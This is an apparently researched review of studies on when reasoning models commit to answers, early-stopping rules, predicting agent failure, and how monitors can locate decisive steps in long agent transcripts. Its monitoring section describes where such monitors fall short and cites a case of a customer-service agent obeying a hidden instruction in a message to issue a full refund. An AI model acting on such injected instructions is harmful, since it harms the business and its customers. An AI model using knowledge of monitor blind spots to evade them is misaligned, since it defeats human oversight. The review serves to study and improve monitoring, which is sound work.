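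The answer can still change after the chain of thought is finished. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied models that answer questions about images. In 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it. The researchers left the reasoning text unchanged but shifted some of the model's attention from the text to the image as it wrote the answer. This corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong. The stability of some wrong answers therefore depended on how much the model relied on its written reasoning.

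### Is the later text idle?

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They add that it may still adjust the model's confidence or help with later questions. A more basic problem is that we can only tell in hindsight when the answer settled. If a check finds an error and changes the answer, the answer settles after that check. The checks that come after settling are therefore only those that found nothing, so they will always seem to have no effect.

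This can be misleading. Suppose a model spends half its tokens solving a problem and half checking the solution. Its first answer is right 90% of the time, and the check corrects every error at the end. The answer settles at the halfway point in nine runs out of ten, so on average 45% of the tokens come after it has settled. That is within the range that Min and colleagues report for real models. Yet without the checks, accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%.

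Genuine checks sometimes correct a wrong answer. When DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python, the probe in *Reasoning Theater* reached 90% confidence in a choice that was right only for Python 2. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct choice. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

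Stopping rules offer the best test because they can use only what the model has written so far. Min and colleagues compared several on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive forced answers agree. Dynasor also checks for signs of certainty, and DEER stops when confidence passes a threshold. Their own method, PUMA, waits until the model's reasoning steps begin to repeat each other, then requires two forced answers to agree with high confidence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the share of tokens saved.

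| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0%, 0% | 64.3%, 0% | 81.7%, 0% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1%, 82% | 21.9%, 84% | 23.2%, 91% |
| Dynasor | 45.9%, 37% | 58.3%, −5% | 79.7%, 3% |
| DEER | 57.9%, 22% | 61.2%, −31% | 81.3%, 22% |
| PUMA | 60.2%, 36% | 64.7%, 20% | 82.5%, 28% |

Answer Convergence fails badly because consecutive forced answers usually agree long before the final answer is stable. In the first tenth of the reasoning in the grid experiment, the preferred move stayed the same from one check to the next about 87% of the time, but it later changed several times. The savings are negative in some cases because writing the forced answers can take more tokens than stopping early saves.

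PUMA roughly preserves accuracy, but its small gains over full reasoning are weak evidence that long reasoning lowers accuracy. The overall score weights each benchmark equally, even though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. With PUMA, Qwen3-30B gained 6.7 points on AIME 2024, equivalent to two problems, but lost 2.7 points on the much larger OlympiadBench.

*Settle* gives a clearer estimate of how much a perfect stopping rule could improve accuracy. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B solved 85.6% of MATH-500 problems, and stopping each solution at the best point, chosen with hindsight, would have raised that to 94.4%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the figures were 94.0% and 95.4%. So most of the gain at the lower limit probably came from solutions that hit the token limit, and only a little from correct answers that later reasoning changed to wrong ones.

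Stopping early can take less compute with a probe, because the model doesn't have to write trial answers. Scalena and colleagues report median savings of up to 55% of the reasoning tokens, reached by Gemma 4 on MATH-500 and by Qwen3-14B on one of the other datasets. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

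The accuracy lost by stopping early varies greatly between tasks. Boppana and colleagues could skip 68% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 97% of its accuracy on each. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, the probe that Scalena and colleagues had trained on mathematics saved only 6% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

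## Does early uncertainty warn of failure?

A model can settle early on a wrong answer. If it were unusually uncertain at the start of such an attempt, a monitor could step in before it wrote thousands more tokens or made dozens of tool calls. Studies disagree about how well early uncertainty predicts failure. On single problems, the first few hundred tokens predict failure almost as well as the complete reasoning does, but neither predicts it very well. For AI agents working on multi-step tasks, uncertainty is a very weak predictor halfway through web research and a noticeably better one in coding.

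### Committed and persistent failure

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, compared uncertainty at the beginning of a chain of thought with uncertainty over the whole of it. They gave models from five families questions in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled one solution per question. They computed the average and the maximum of five uncertainty measures, such as entropy and the gap between the two highest token probabilities, over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of each solution and over the complete text. For each length, a simple classifier used the resulting ten numbers to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

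They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Suppose we rank the solutions from most to least suspicious and check them in that order. Recall is the share of all wrong answers found so far, and precision is the share of checked solutions that turned out to be wrong. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate. A PR-AUC of 0.4 is therefore good if 10% of the answers are wrong, but no better than chance if 40% are.

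Thoria and colleagues found two patterns. In the first, which they call committed failure, PR-AUC peaks at an early window and falls as the classifier receives more text. They interpret this as the model locking onto a wrong path, and call the peak window the commitment point. For Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, PR-AUC was 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the complete text. In the second, persistent uncertainty, no early window gives a higher PR-AUC than the complete text, which they interpret as the model never settling on a path. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, PR-AUC rose from about 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the complete text.

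Of 23 cases, 14 were classed as committed and nine as persistent. When the committed cases were pooled, the best early window had a PR-AUC only 0.013 higher than the complete text, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020.

The commitment point marks where a classifier does best across a whole set of questions, so it can't show which token settled any particular answer. It has little in common with the commitment boundary of Scalena and colleagues, which is based on the forced answers in one text.

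### Why 14 out of 14 proves little

The early window was better in all 14 committed cases, but no other result was possible, because a case counts as committed only if an early window did better. The odds of this happening by chance, about 1 in 16,000 if each case were equally likely to go either way, therefore don't apply. Thoria and colleagues also report that 20 of all 23 cases went in the predicted direction, but that test has the same problem, because they sorted the cases by the result that the test then counts.

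Choosing the best window adds another bias. If six early windows were only as good as the complete text and their errors were independent, at least one would still look better 63 times out of 64. The windows overlap, so the real figure is lower, but noise would still inflate the best window's result. The intervals appear to treat that window as fixed in advance, so even the gain of 0.013 is probably too high. A sound test would be to choose the window on half of the questions and measure the gain on the other half.

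The labels also look unstable. In the paper's table of every window's results, Qwen3.5-9B on science questions gains 0.029 at 400 tokens but is labeled persistent. Qwen3.5-2B on school mathematics gains at most 0.005, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.045, but is labeled committed. For Gemma 4 on competition mathematics, no early window beat the complete text, but when the researchers split those questions by difficulty, three of the four groups were labeled committed.

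Even a large, reliable gain wouldn't show that the model had committed to an answer. The complete text includes the early window, so it can't contain less information about failure. PR-AUC can still fall when the classifier uses the complete text, because it receives only averages and maxima, in which later tokens can obscure the early ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes features that avoid this problem by averaging the early, middle and late parts of a text separately. An early signal may also reflect only how hard the question is, as with probes that read the end of the question.

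There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that the beginning of a solution is often nearly as useful for predicting failure as the whole. Gemma 4 got about 22% of the science questions wrong, and PR-AUC for detecting those errors was 0.38 after 128 tokens and 0.40 for the complete text.

Comparing several solutions works much better than either. Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per science question from three models and measured how many agreed with the majority answer. Agreement predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for uncertainty in a single solution. Adding uncertainty to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but the margin of error for each model included zero.

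Agreement was also the better warning sign for Gemma 4, the only committed case of the three. This fits poorly with the theory that a committed model should repeat the same wrong answer and make the vote look safe. Uncertainty was still useful for saving work. The researchers could skip the vote on the 30% of questions where Gemma 4 was most confident without missing any of the 20 on which the vote was wrong. Skipping 30% at random would miss about six of them.

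### Web research

Agents take longer over a task than a model takes to solve one problem, so an early warning of failure would save more time. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of difficult questions: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls, and tried every question eight times.

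At each step, the agent stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures from token probabilities, including average entropy and the highest surprisal of any token. At every tenth of the run, they tested how well each signal up to that point predicted a wrong final answer.

Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. It beat the token-based measures in nearly every combination of model and benchmark. One exception was Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp, where the highest token entropy, averaged over the last three steps, reached 0.82, compared with 0.79 for stated confidence. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

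The agents' stated confidence ranked finished runs well but was much too high. Halfway through a run, it averaged 77%, while only 31% of the runs succeeded.

The prompt's wording is unlikely to be the main reason that early confidence predicts little, though it may contribute. In the main experiment, the agents had to say how likely the current action was to find relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. An agent can be rightly confident in a search and still end with a wrong answer. Li, Yu and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model and two benchmarks. Confidence still predicted little until near the end of the run.

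### Path switching

They favor path switching as the explanation, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent must identify Francis L. Bartels from the clues that he was a school headmaster between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
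| 2 | Search again with similar words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to a search combining all three clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

Confidence was lowest at step 4, the search that led to the answer. A monitor set to interrupt the agent whenever its confidence fell below 60% would have interrupted it at that step. The earlier values of 70% and 65% were for searches that the agent soon gave up, so they had little bearing on the outcome.

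Such switches are common. A search for phrases such as "try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. For Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 37% and 1.3. These are underestimates, because the search caught only about three quarters of the switches that human annotators marked.

In the five steps before an agent's last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC just before the last switch was 0.49 for hard questions, 0.54 for medium ones and 0.57 for easy ones. Five steps after the switch, it was 0.74, 0.82 and 0.77.

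This is suggestive, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. A better test would compare steps with and without a recent switch that are equally far from the end.

The number of switches also suggests that path switching is only part of the explanation. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, agents switched 2.1 times per run on average, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. Yet stated confidence halfway through TerminalBench runs predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. The comparison is rough, since the switch counts for Humanity's Last Exam presumably include short runs that the AUROC analysis leaves out.

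Li, Yu and colleagues offer another reason for the difference, which seems at least as important. A useless web search only wastes time, but a bad command can delete or alter files that the agent needs later. Early trouble is therefore more likely to last until the end of a coding task, and confidence that reflects this trouble will predict the outcome better.

### Stepping in during a run or after it

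The same study compared two ways of using stated confidence. One makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three benchmarks.

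The result supports waiting until the end, but the two methods differ in more than their timing. A restart clears a confused search history, and the hint rules out one wrong answer. Measuring how much the final confidence contributes would also require restarting runs at random for the same total number of steps.

An agent's actions give some early evidence of failure. GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by another model, GLM-4.7, and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's judgement had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

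### The next command in a coding task

Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, report a stronger signal from token probabilities, but over a much shorter horizon. They use only the last three steps to estimate whether the agent's next tool call will run without an error.

Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, so Grotov and Malykh use a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to calculate probabilities for the agent's text. They call it a draft model, after the small model that proposes text in speculative decoding, although here it only scores text the agent has already written. The 1 − q limit doesn't apply to these scores because they come from the draft model's probabilities, not the agent's.

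In 500 runs, entropy was high while the agent reasoned and dropped sharply when it began to write the tool call, which has to follow a strict format. When a tool call failed, entropy tended to be higher than usual in the reasoning before it and lower than usual in the call. An average over the whole step mixes these opposite signals, so Grotov and Malykh calculate separate features for reasoning and action. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

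| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.57 |
| Draft model without extra training | 0.61 |
| Agent's own token probabilities, averaged over the run | 0.65 |
| Draft model trained on agent transcripts, reasoning and action combined | 0.71 |
| The same draft model, reasoning and action separate | 0.76 |
| Classifier using the agent's own token probabilities in more detail | 0.82 |

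It is unclear why failing calls look more certain, but repetition might be one reason. If an agent resends a failed command, the text is easy to predict from the earlier copy, and the command will probably fail again. Grotov and Malykh don't test this explanation.

They also built a gate that blocks a tool call when the predicted chance of an error is high and prompts the agent to plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the share of calls with errors from 21% to 15% and token use by 14%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 49% to 44%. On a set of data-analysis tasks, errors fell from 14% to 6%, and the share solved went from 64% to 63%.

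With 500 tasks, a drop from 49% to 44% could be chance. If it is real, one reason may be that not every command that returns an error is a mistake. Programmers often reproduce a bug before fixing it by running a test they expect to fail, and the study would normally count that as an error. Preventing such errors would deprive the agent of useful information. In any case, the method predicts errors in individual commands, which is easier than predicting early on whether the whole job will fail.

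### TRACER and function words

If connectives and grammatical words account for much of a text's surprisal, leaving them out might make the rest more informative. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this idea as part of a score for customer-service agents. They tested the score on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telephone company.

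TRACER averages the surprisal of the tokens in each message, excluding function words such as "the", highly predictable tokens and tokens made up only of digits. Leaving out digits may be a mistake, since a wrong date or order number can ruin a booking. In the deletion experiments on mathematics, numbers were among the most useful tokens to keep.

Three more signals do not use token probabilities. One measures how closely the agent repeats an earlier message, another measures how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the call, and the last measures how far the customer's reply differs from the agent's message. The risk of each step is the largest of the four weighted signals, and the score for the whole conversation depends mainly on its riskiest steps.

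Across three models and three kinds of business, TRACER predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.65 for ordinary entropy and 0.29 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The study never tests the filtered surprisal alone, so the improvement can't be credited to removing function words. Repetition may well contribute more. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an average repetition score of 0.98 at the most anomalous step of failed runs, but it chose that step using its own risk score, which may depend on repetition.

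Tayebati and colleagues also present TRACER as an early warning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised an alarm within the first fifth of the conversation in 97% of the failed retail tasks, but they counted alarms only in failed runs.

If the alarm ranks runs as the final score does, with an AUROC of 0.67, at least 31% of successful runs would also trigger it. To see why, pair each failed run with each successful run. If 97% of failed runs are above the alarm threshold and a share s of successful runs are below it, then at least 0.97 × s of the pairs are in the right order, with the failed run scoring higher. The AUROC limits this share to 0.67, so s is at most 0.67/0.97, or about 69%. The real alarm uses a running score, so the exact share could differ.

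### Confidence against a step counter

Failing agents often continue until they run out of steps, so the number of steps taken can predict failure without any measure of uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) experimentally compares step count with the agent's stated confidence. At each step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and each estimate counted as a separate prediction.

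| Agent and task | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions combining several facts | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | 0.29 | 0.77 |

The first task allowed at most six steps, and most runs took exactly three, so the step count varied too little to help much in predicting failure. The difference in that row wasn't statistically reliable. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, its stated confidence clearly ranked runs better than the step count did. The household tasks, from a text simulation called ALFWorld, allowed 50 steps, and successful runs ended early while failing ones tended to continue to the limit.

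Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means higher confidence went with failure. This could happen even if confidence ranked the runs correctly at any given step. Llama's estimated chance of success averaged about 62% over the first ten steps and was 83% or more over the last ten, although nearly all the runs still going by then would fail. Combining all the steps therefore pairs high confidence with the late steps of failing runs. An AUROC calculated separately for each step would show whether confidence was also misleading at a fixed point in the run.

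The household simulation also shows how confident agents were when they first went wrong. Its planner calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted an action as an error if it increased that number. In runs with an error, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, Qwen's stated confidence in its action averaged 86% and Llama's 84%. Llama's figure is close to its average over all steps, so its confidence gave almost no sign of the error.

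In about 60% of these runs, the agent got back to at least as good a position as before the error. Yet only 10% of them succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama, compared with 51% and 32% of all runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps lost in undoing the damage. Harder tasks probably also produce more errors, so runs with errors would succeed less often even if the errors did little harm.

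### Why the studies disagree

The results are easier to reconcile when we compare what each study predicted and when.

| Study | Signal | What it predicts | Time of prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yu and colleagues, web research | Best of five signals | Wrong final answer | Halfway | At most 0.60 |
| Li, Yu and colleagues, web research | Stated confidence | Wrong final answer | End of run | 0.85 |
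| Li, Yu and colleagues, command-line tasks | Stated confidence | Failed task | Halfway | 0.66–0.78 |
| Grotov and Malykh, bug fixing | Draft model's probabilities | Error in the next tool call | Just before the call | 0.76 |
| Tayebati and colleagues, customer service | Surprisal, repetition and mismatches | Failed task | End of run | 0.67–0.81 |
| Lin and colleagues, household tasks | Stated confidence | Failed task | All steps combined | 0.29–0.53 |

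Most of the high values come from predictions made close to the event. An agent that has finished its research can compare its answer with the evidence it found, and any mistake in a tool call is already present once the call is written. Halfway through a research task, the search that will decide the outcome may not have happened yet, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's current state would leave the result uncertain. Command-line tasks are the main exception, probably because early actions have lasting effects.

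The relationship between entropy and failure can also reverse depending on the software that connects a model to its tools, in addition to the contrast between reasoning and action in coding. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on questions about images with several such programs. With one program, and when the model answered directly, wrong runs tended to be long and have low entropy. With another, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones. A rule that treats high entropy as a warning could therefore work in one set-up and fail in another.

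Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make these signals look more predictive than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Of the results discussed here, the grouped BrowseComp results come closest to that comparison, and they were near chance just before the last switch.

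Detecting a failing run is also easier than finding the step at which to help it. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) returned to every step before the last in 1,864 agent runs and gave the agent one of four kinds of help, such as a prompt to reflect or a next action chosen by a stronger model. They then let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 continuations. On tasks where the agent wrote code to operate simulated apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures from the complete run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73.

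Within a failed run, however, the most uncertain steps were rarely the ones where help improved the result most. For advice based on past failures, the best of the 14 measures had a median rank correlation of 0.15 with the benefit of helping at each step. That measure was the probability the model gave to its own step being correct, which was among the weakest at detecting failing runs with one of the two agents. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because each kind of help seems to have been tried only once at each step, and a single success or failure is a noisy estimate of its benefit.

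## What should a monitor of long agent transcripts measure?

A person supervising agents may have to find a few decisive places in a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can reveal. Surprisal can help find some mistakes by narrowing the search for places where the run could have gone differently. It is little help in finding an unauthorised action that the agent was almost certain to take, so a monitor also has to check what the agent did.

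### Averages, peaks and length

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 bits, and 20 of them are decision points with 3 bits each. Each decision point is 2.7 bits above the average, so together they add 54 bits and raise the mean by about 0.0005 bits. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the mean of 100,000 independent tokens varies by about 0.003 bits from run to run. That variation would hide the decision points' effect on the mean, even if every task were equally predictable.

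The highest surprisal in the transcript has a different problem, which is that it grows with the transcript's length. Suppose 2% of ordinary tokens have a surprisal of at least 3 bits, and this share halves with each additional bit.

| Tokens in the transcript | Rise in the mean from 20 decision points | Ordinary tokens with at least 3 bits | Typical highest surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.054 bits | 20 | 7 bits |
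| 100,000 | 0.0005 bits | 2,000 | 14 bits |

In the longer transcript, a search for tokens with at least 3 bits would return about a hundred ordinary tokens for every decision point. An alarm for any token above 10 bits would mostly flag long runs.

Such an alarm could still look successful in a test, because failing runs are often longer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that the number of steps alone predicted failure in customer-service runs with an AUROC of 0.72. A simple correction for length may not be enough. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tried to improve predictions of failure in coding runs by adding information about how the steps depend on each other. This raised AUROC by 0.147 when they assumed a straight-line relationship between run size and failure, but the gain vanished when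 they allowed a curve.

Combining confidence scores from single steps doesn't solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues point out that accurate confidence at every step doesn't determine the chance that a whole run succeeds. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a fatal error, 37% of runs succeed when the errors are independent, but 99% succeed when all the errors fall in the same runs.

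### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good runs. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged runs, or 1.6%, are bad, so a reviewer has to open about 63 flagged transcripts to find each bad run.

Catching more of the bad runs barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor flagged all 100 bad runs, that share would be 2%. If it caught 80% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real.

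Naagarajan and Streif report a similar calculation for a detector that compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, 25% of its alarms are real when 5% of runs fail, and 6% are real when 1% fail. Both figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. If only one run in 1,000 failed, 0.6% of alarms would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace the reviewer.

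The same arithmetic applies within a transcript, where 20 decision points in 100,000 tokens are one in 5,000. A filter that catches 80% of them and wrongly keeps 1% of the other tokens would return 16 decision points and about 1,000 false positives. So no realistic score for single tokens can isolate the decision points on its own, but one that takes little compute can narrow down where to look more closely.

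### A staged search

Resampling at every token is impractical for a long transcript, because the number of tokens to generate grows with the square of the transcript's length. Sampling 30 continuations at each position of a 100,000-token transcript would mean generating about 150 billion tokens. The table below shows a plan that needs less computation, for an agent that took 100 steps of about 1,000 tokens each. The numbers of tokens and steps that pass each filter are invented.

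| Stage | What remains to check | New tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Score every token by surprisal and keep those with at least 0.32 bits | 15,000 tokens | None |
| Keep those that name a tool, an argument, a target or a conclusion | 60 tokens in 40 steps | Few |
| Rewrite each of the 40 steps 30 times without running any tools | 5 steps | 1.2 million |
| Continue the run to its end 30 times from before and 30 times from after each of the 5 steps | Steps that changed the outcome | 15 million |

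The surprisal threshold keeps every token that could have shifted the outcome distribution by 20 percentage points. The next filter removes most connectives and variations in wording. Ordinary software can pick out tool names and arguments, such as a file to delete or an account to refund, because tool calls follow a fixed format. Marking conclusions in the agent's reasoning, such as "the bug is in the date parser", requires a small model.

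Rewriting a step starts at its beginning, so it includes any "Wait" or change of plan just before the tool call. If 29 of the 30 versions make the same call, the agent was probably going to make it anyway, and the monitor can drop the step. If the calls differ, only continuing the run will show whether the difference matters, because two searches with different wording may lead to the same page.

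The whole plan takes about 16 million new tokens, roughly 9,000 times fewer than resampling everywhere. That is still 160 times the length of the original transcript, so it makes sense only for runs that already look suspicious or have failed. With thirty continuations on each side of a step, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so only shifts of more than about 25 points will stand out from sampling noise.

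An agent's action is often settled before the step that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and issues the refund. A filter for tool names will find the refund, but rewriting that step will produce the same call nearly every time. The reviewer then has to work backward through the steps until the rewritten versions begin to differ. If the agent would have obeyed the message in every run, rewriting its own steps will show no difference, and the cause is the message.

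### Replaying an agent's step

A researcher can resample ordinary text with only the model and the text so far. An agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites, which the original run may have changed. If the agent has already refunded an order, a replay from before the refund will go wrong unless someone restores the old record. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has since read.

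*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated back office for an online shop, where the same action always has the same result. To return to a step, its software repeats all the earlier recorded actions and checks that every result matches the original exactly. Most real systems don't guarantee that repeating an action will give the same result. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes later steps where a suitable program exists, such as a Python interpreter, and otherwise predicts what would have happened. A wrong prediction can change the apparent cause of the failure. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses imitations instead.

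*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, partly because rounding errors depend on how a server groups its requests. A replay therefore has to insert the recorded steps instead of having the model generate them again.

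A single rerun also proves little. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. Many failed runs will therefore succeed on a second try without correction. Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo, which replays the agent's original action at the same step. They subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the corrected action. At randomly chosen steps, the placebo alone succeeded 28% of the time.

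Suppose a run ended badly, and the agent continues it many times from just before each step. Each continuation resamples that step and all the later ones, which can make an early, irrelevant step look important.

| Continue from just before | Share of bad endings |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20% |
| Step 2 | 20% |
| Step 3 | 20% |
| Step 4 | 95% |
| Step 5 | 100% |

Resampling from any of the first three steps avoids the bad ending in 80% of runs, but only step 3 changes the odds much. Shah proposes choosing the latest step from which the results differ reliably from the original bad ending. The result of that rule depends on the number of continuations. With 20, it would probably give step 3, because 95% is hard to distinguish from 100%. With several hundred, it would give step 4, which made only a small difference. Comparing each row with the next gives step 3 in both cases and matches the definition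 of a decision point.

### How well models find the decisive step by reading

Replaying a run is often impossible, so many researchers have a model read the finished transcript and name the step where the run went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises this practice because it doesn't test whether correcting that step would have changed the outcome.

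*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, the best-known benchmark of this kind, which contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

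In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark, whose short runs average nine steps and long runs average 29. The table shows the share of runs in which each method identified the marked step. The figures for the original paper and for the rules that ignore the text come from Naagarajan and Streif.

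| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 paper's result on each set | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Best probe on a small open model | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Always name the first step (short runs) or the last (long runs) | 16% | 12% |

The newer models do much better than the methods in the original paper, but even the best one misses the marked step in most long runs. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so the gap between 39.3% and 35.7% is one run. Naming the responsible agent is much easier than naming the step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the long runs and the right step in 6.9%.

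The probes did far better than the same small models when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. Another explanation is that the probes learned from labelled examples what the annotators count as decisive, while the prompted models had to guess. Naagarajan and Streif found that explaining what counts as decisive can help a lot. On one set of airline runs, a model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when they told it that if an agent stops too early, the decisive step is the one where the agent gives up.

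The study also shows how much the labels can distort a score. On three sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always picks the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents failed by stopping before they had finished, and by convention the label for such a failure goes at the end. In a larger check of 596 failures, replay confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 11%. The share varied widely by task and agent, and reached 87% for GPT-4.1 in telephone support. When an agent stops early, there may be no wrong step to find, so a monitor should check whether the task is complete.

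Inserting errors deliberately avoids having to guess what caused a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding one error to a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. But an inserted error can leave traces that natural mistakes don't. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in coding runs and found that a simple rule could detect one of their edits perfectly from its trace.

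Canale and Soulis avoid labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and supplies one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there. They tested 13 models on 62 failures with an average of 66 steps. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51 points over the placebo, and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32. No difference between models was statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired.

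In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Two others made the agent read a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three out of five attempts, compared with none. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and made things worse. Corrections at different steps can therefore fix the same failure, so a benchmark that accepts only one step would mark some useful diagnoses as wrong.

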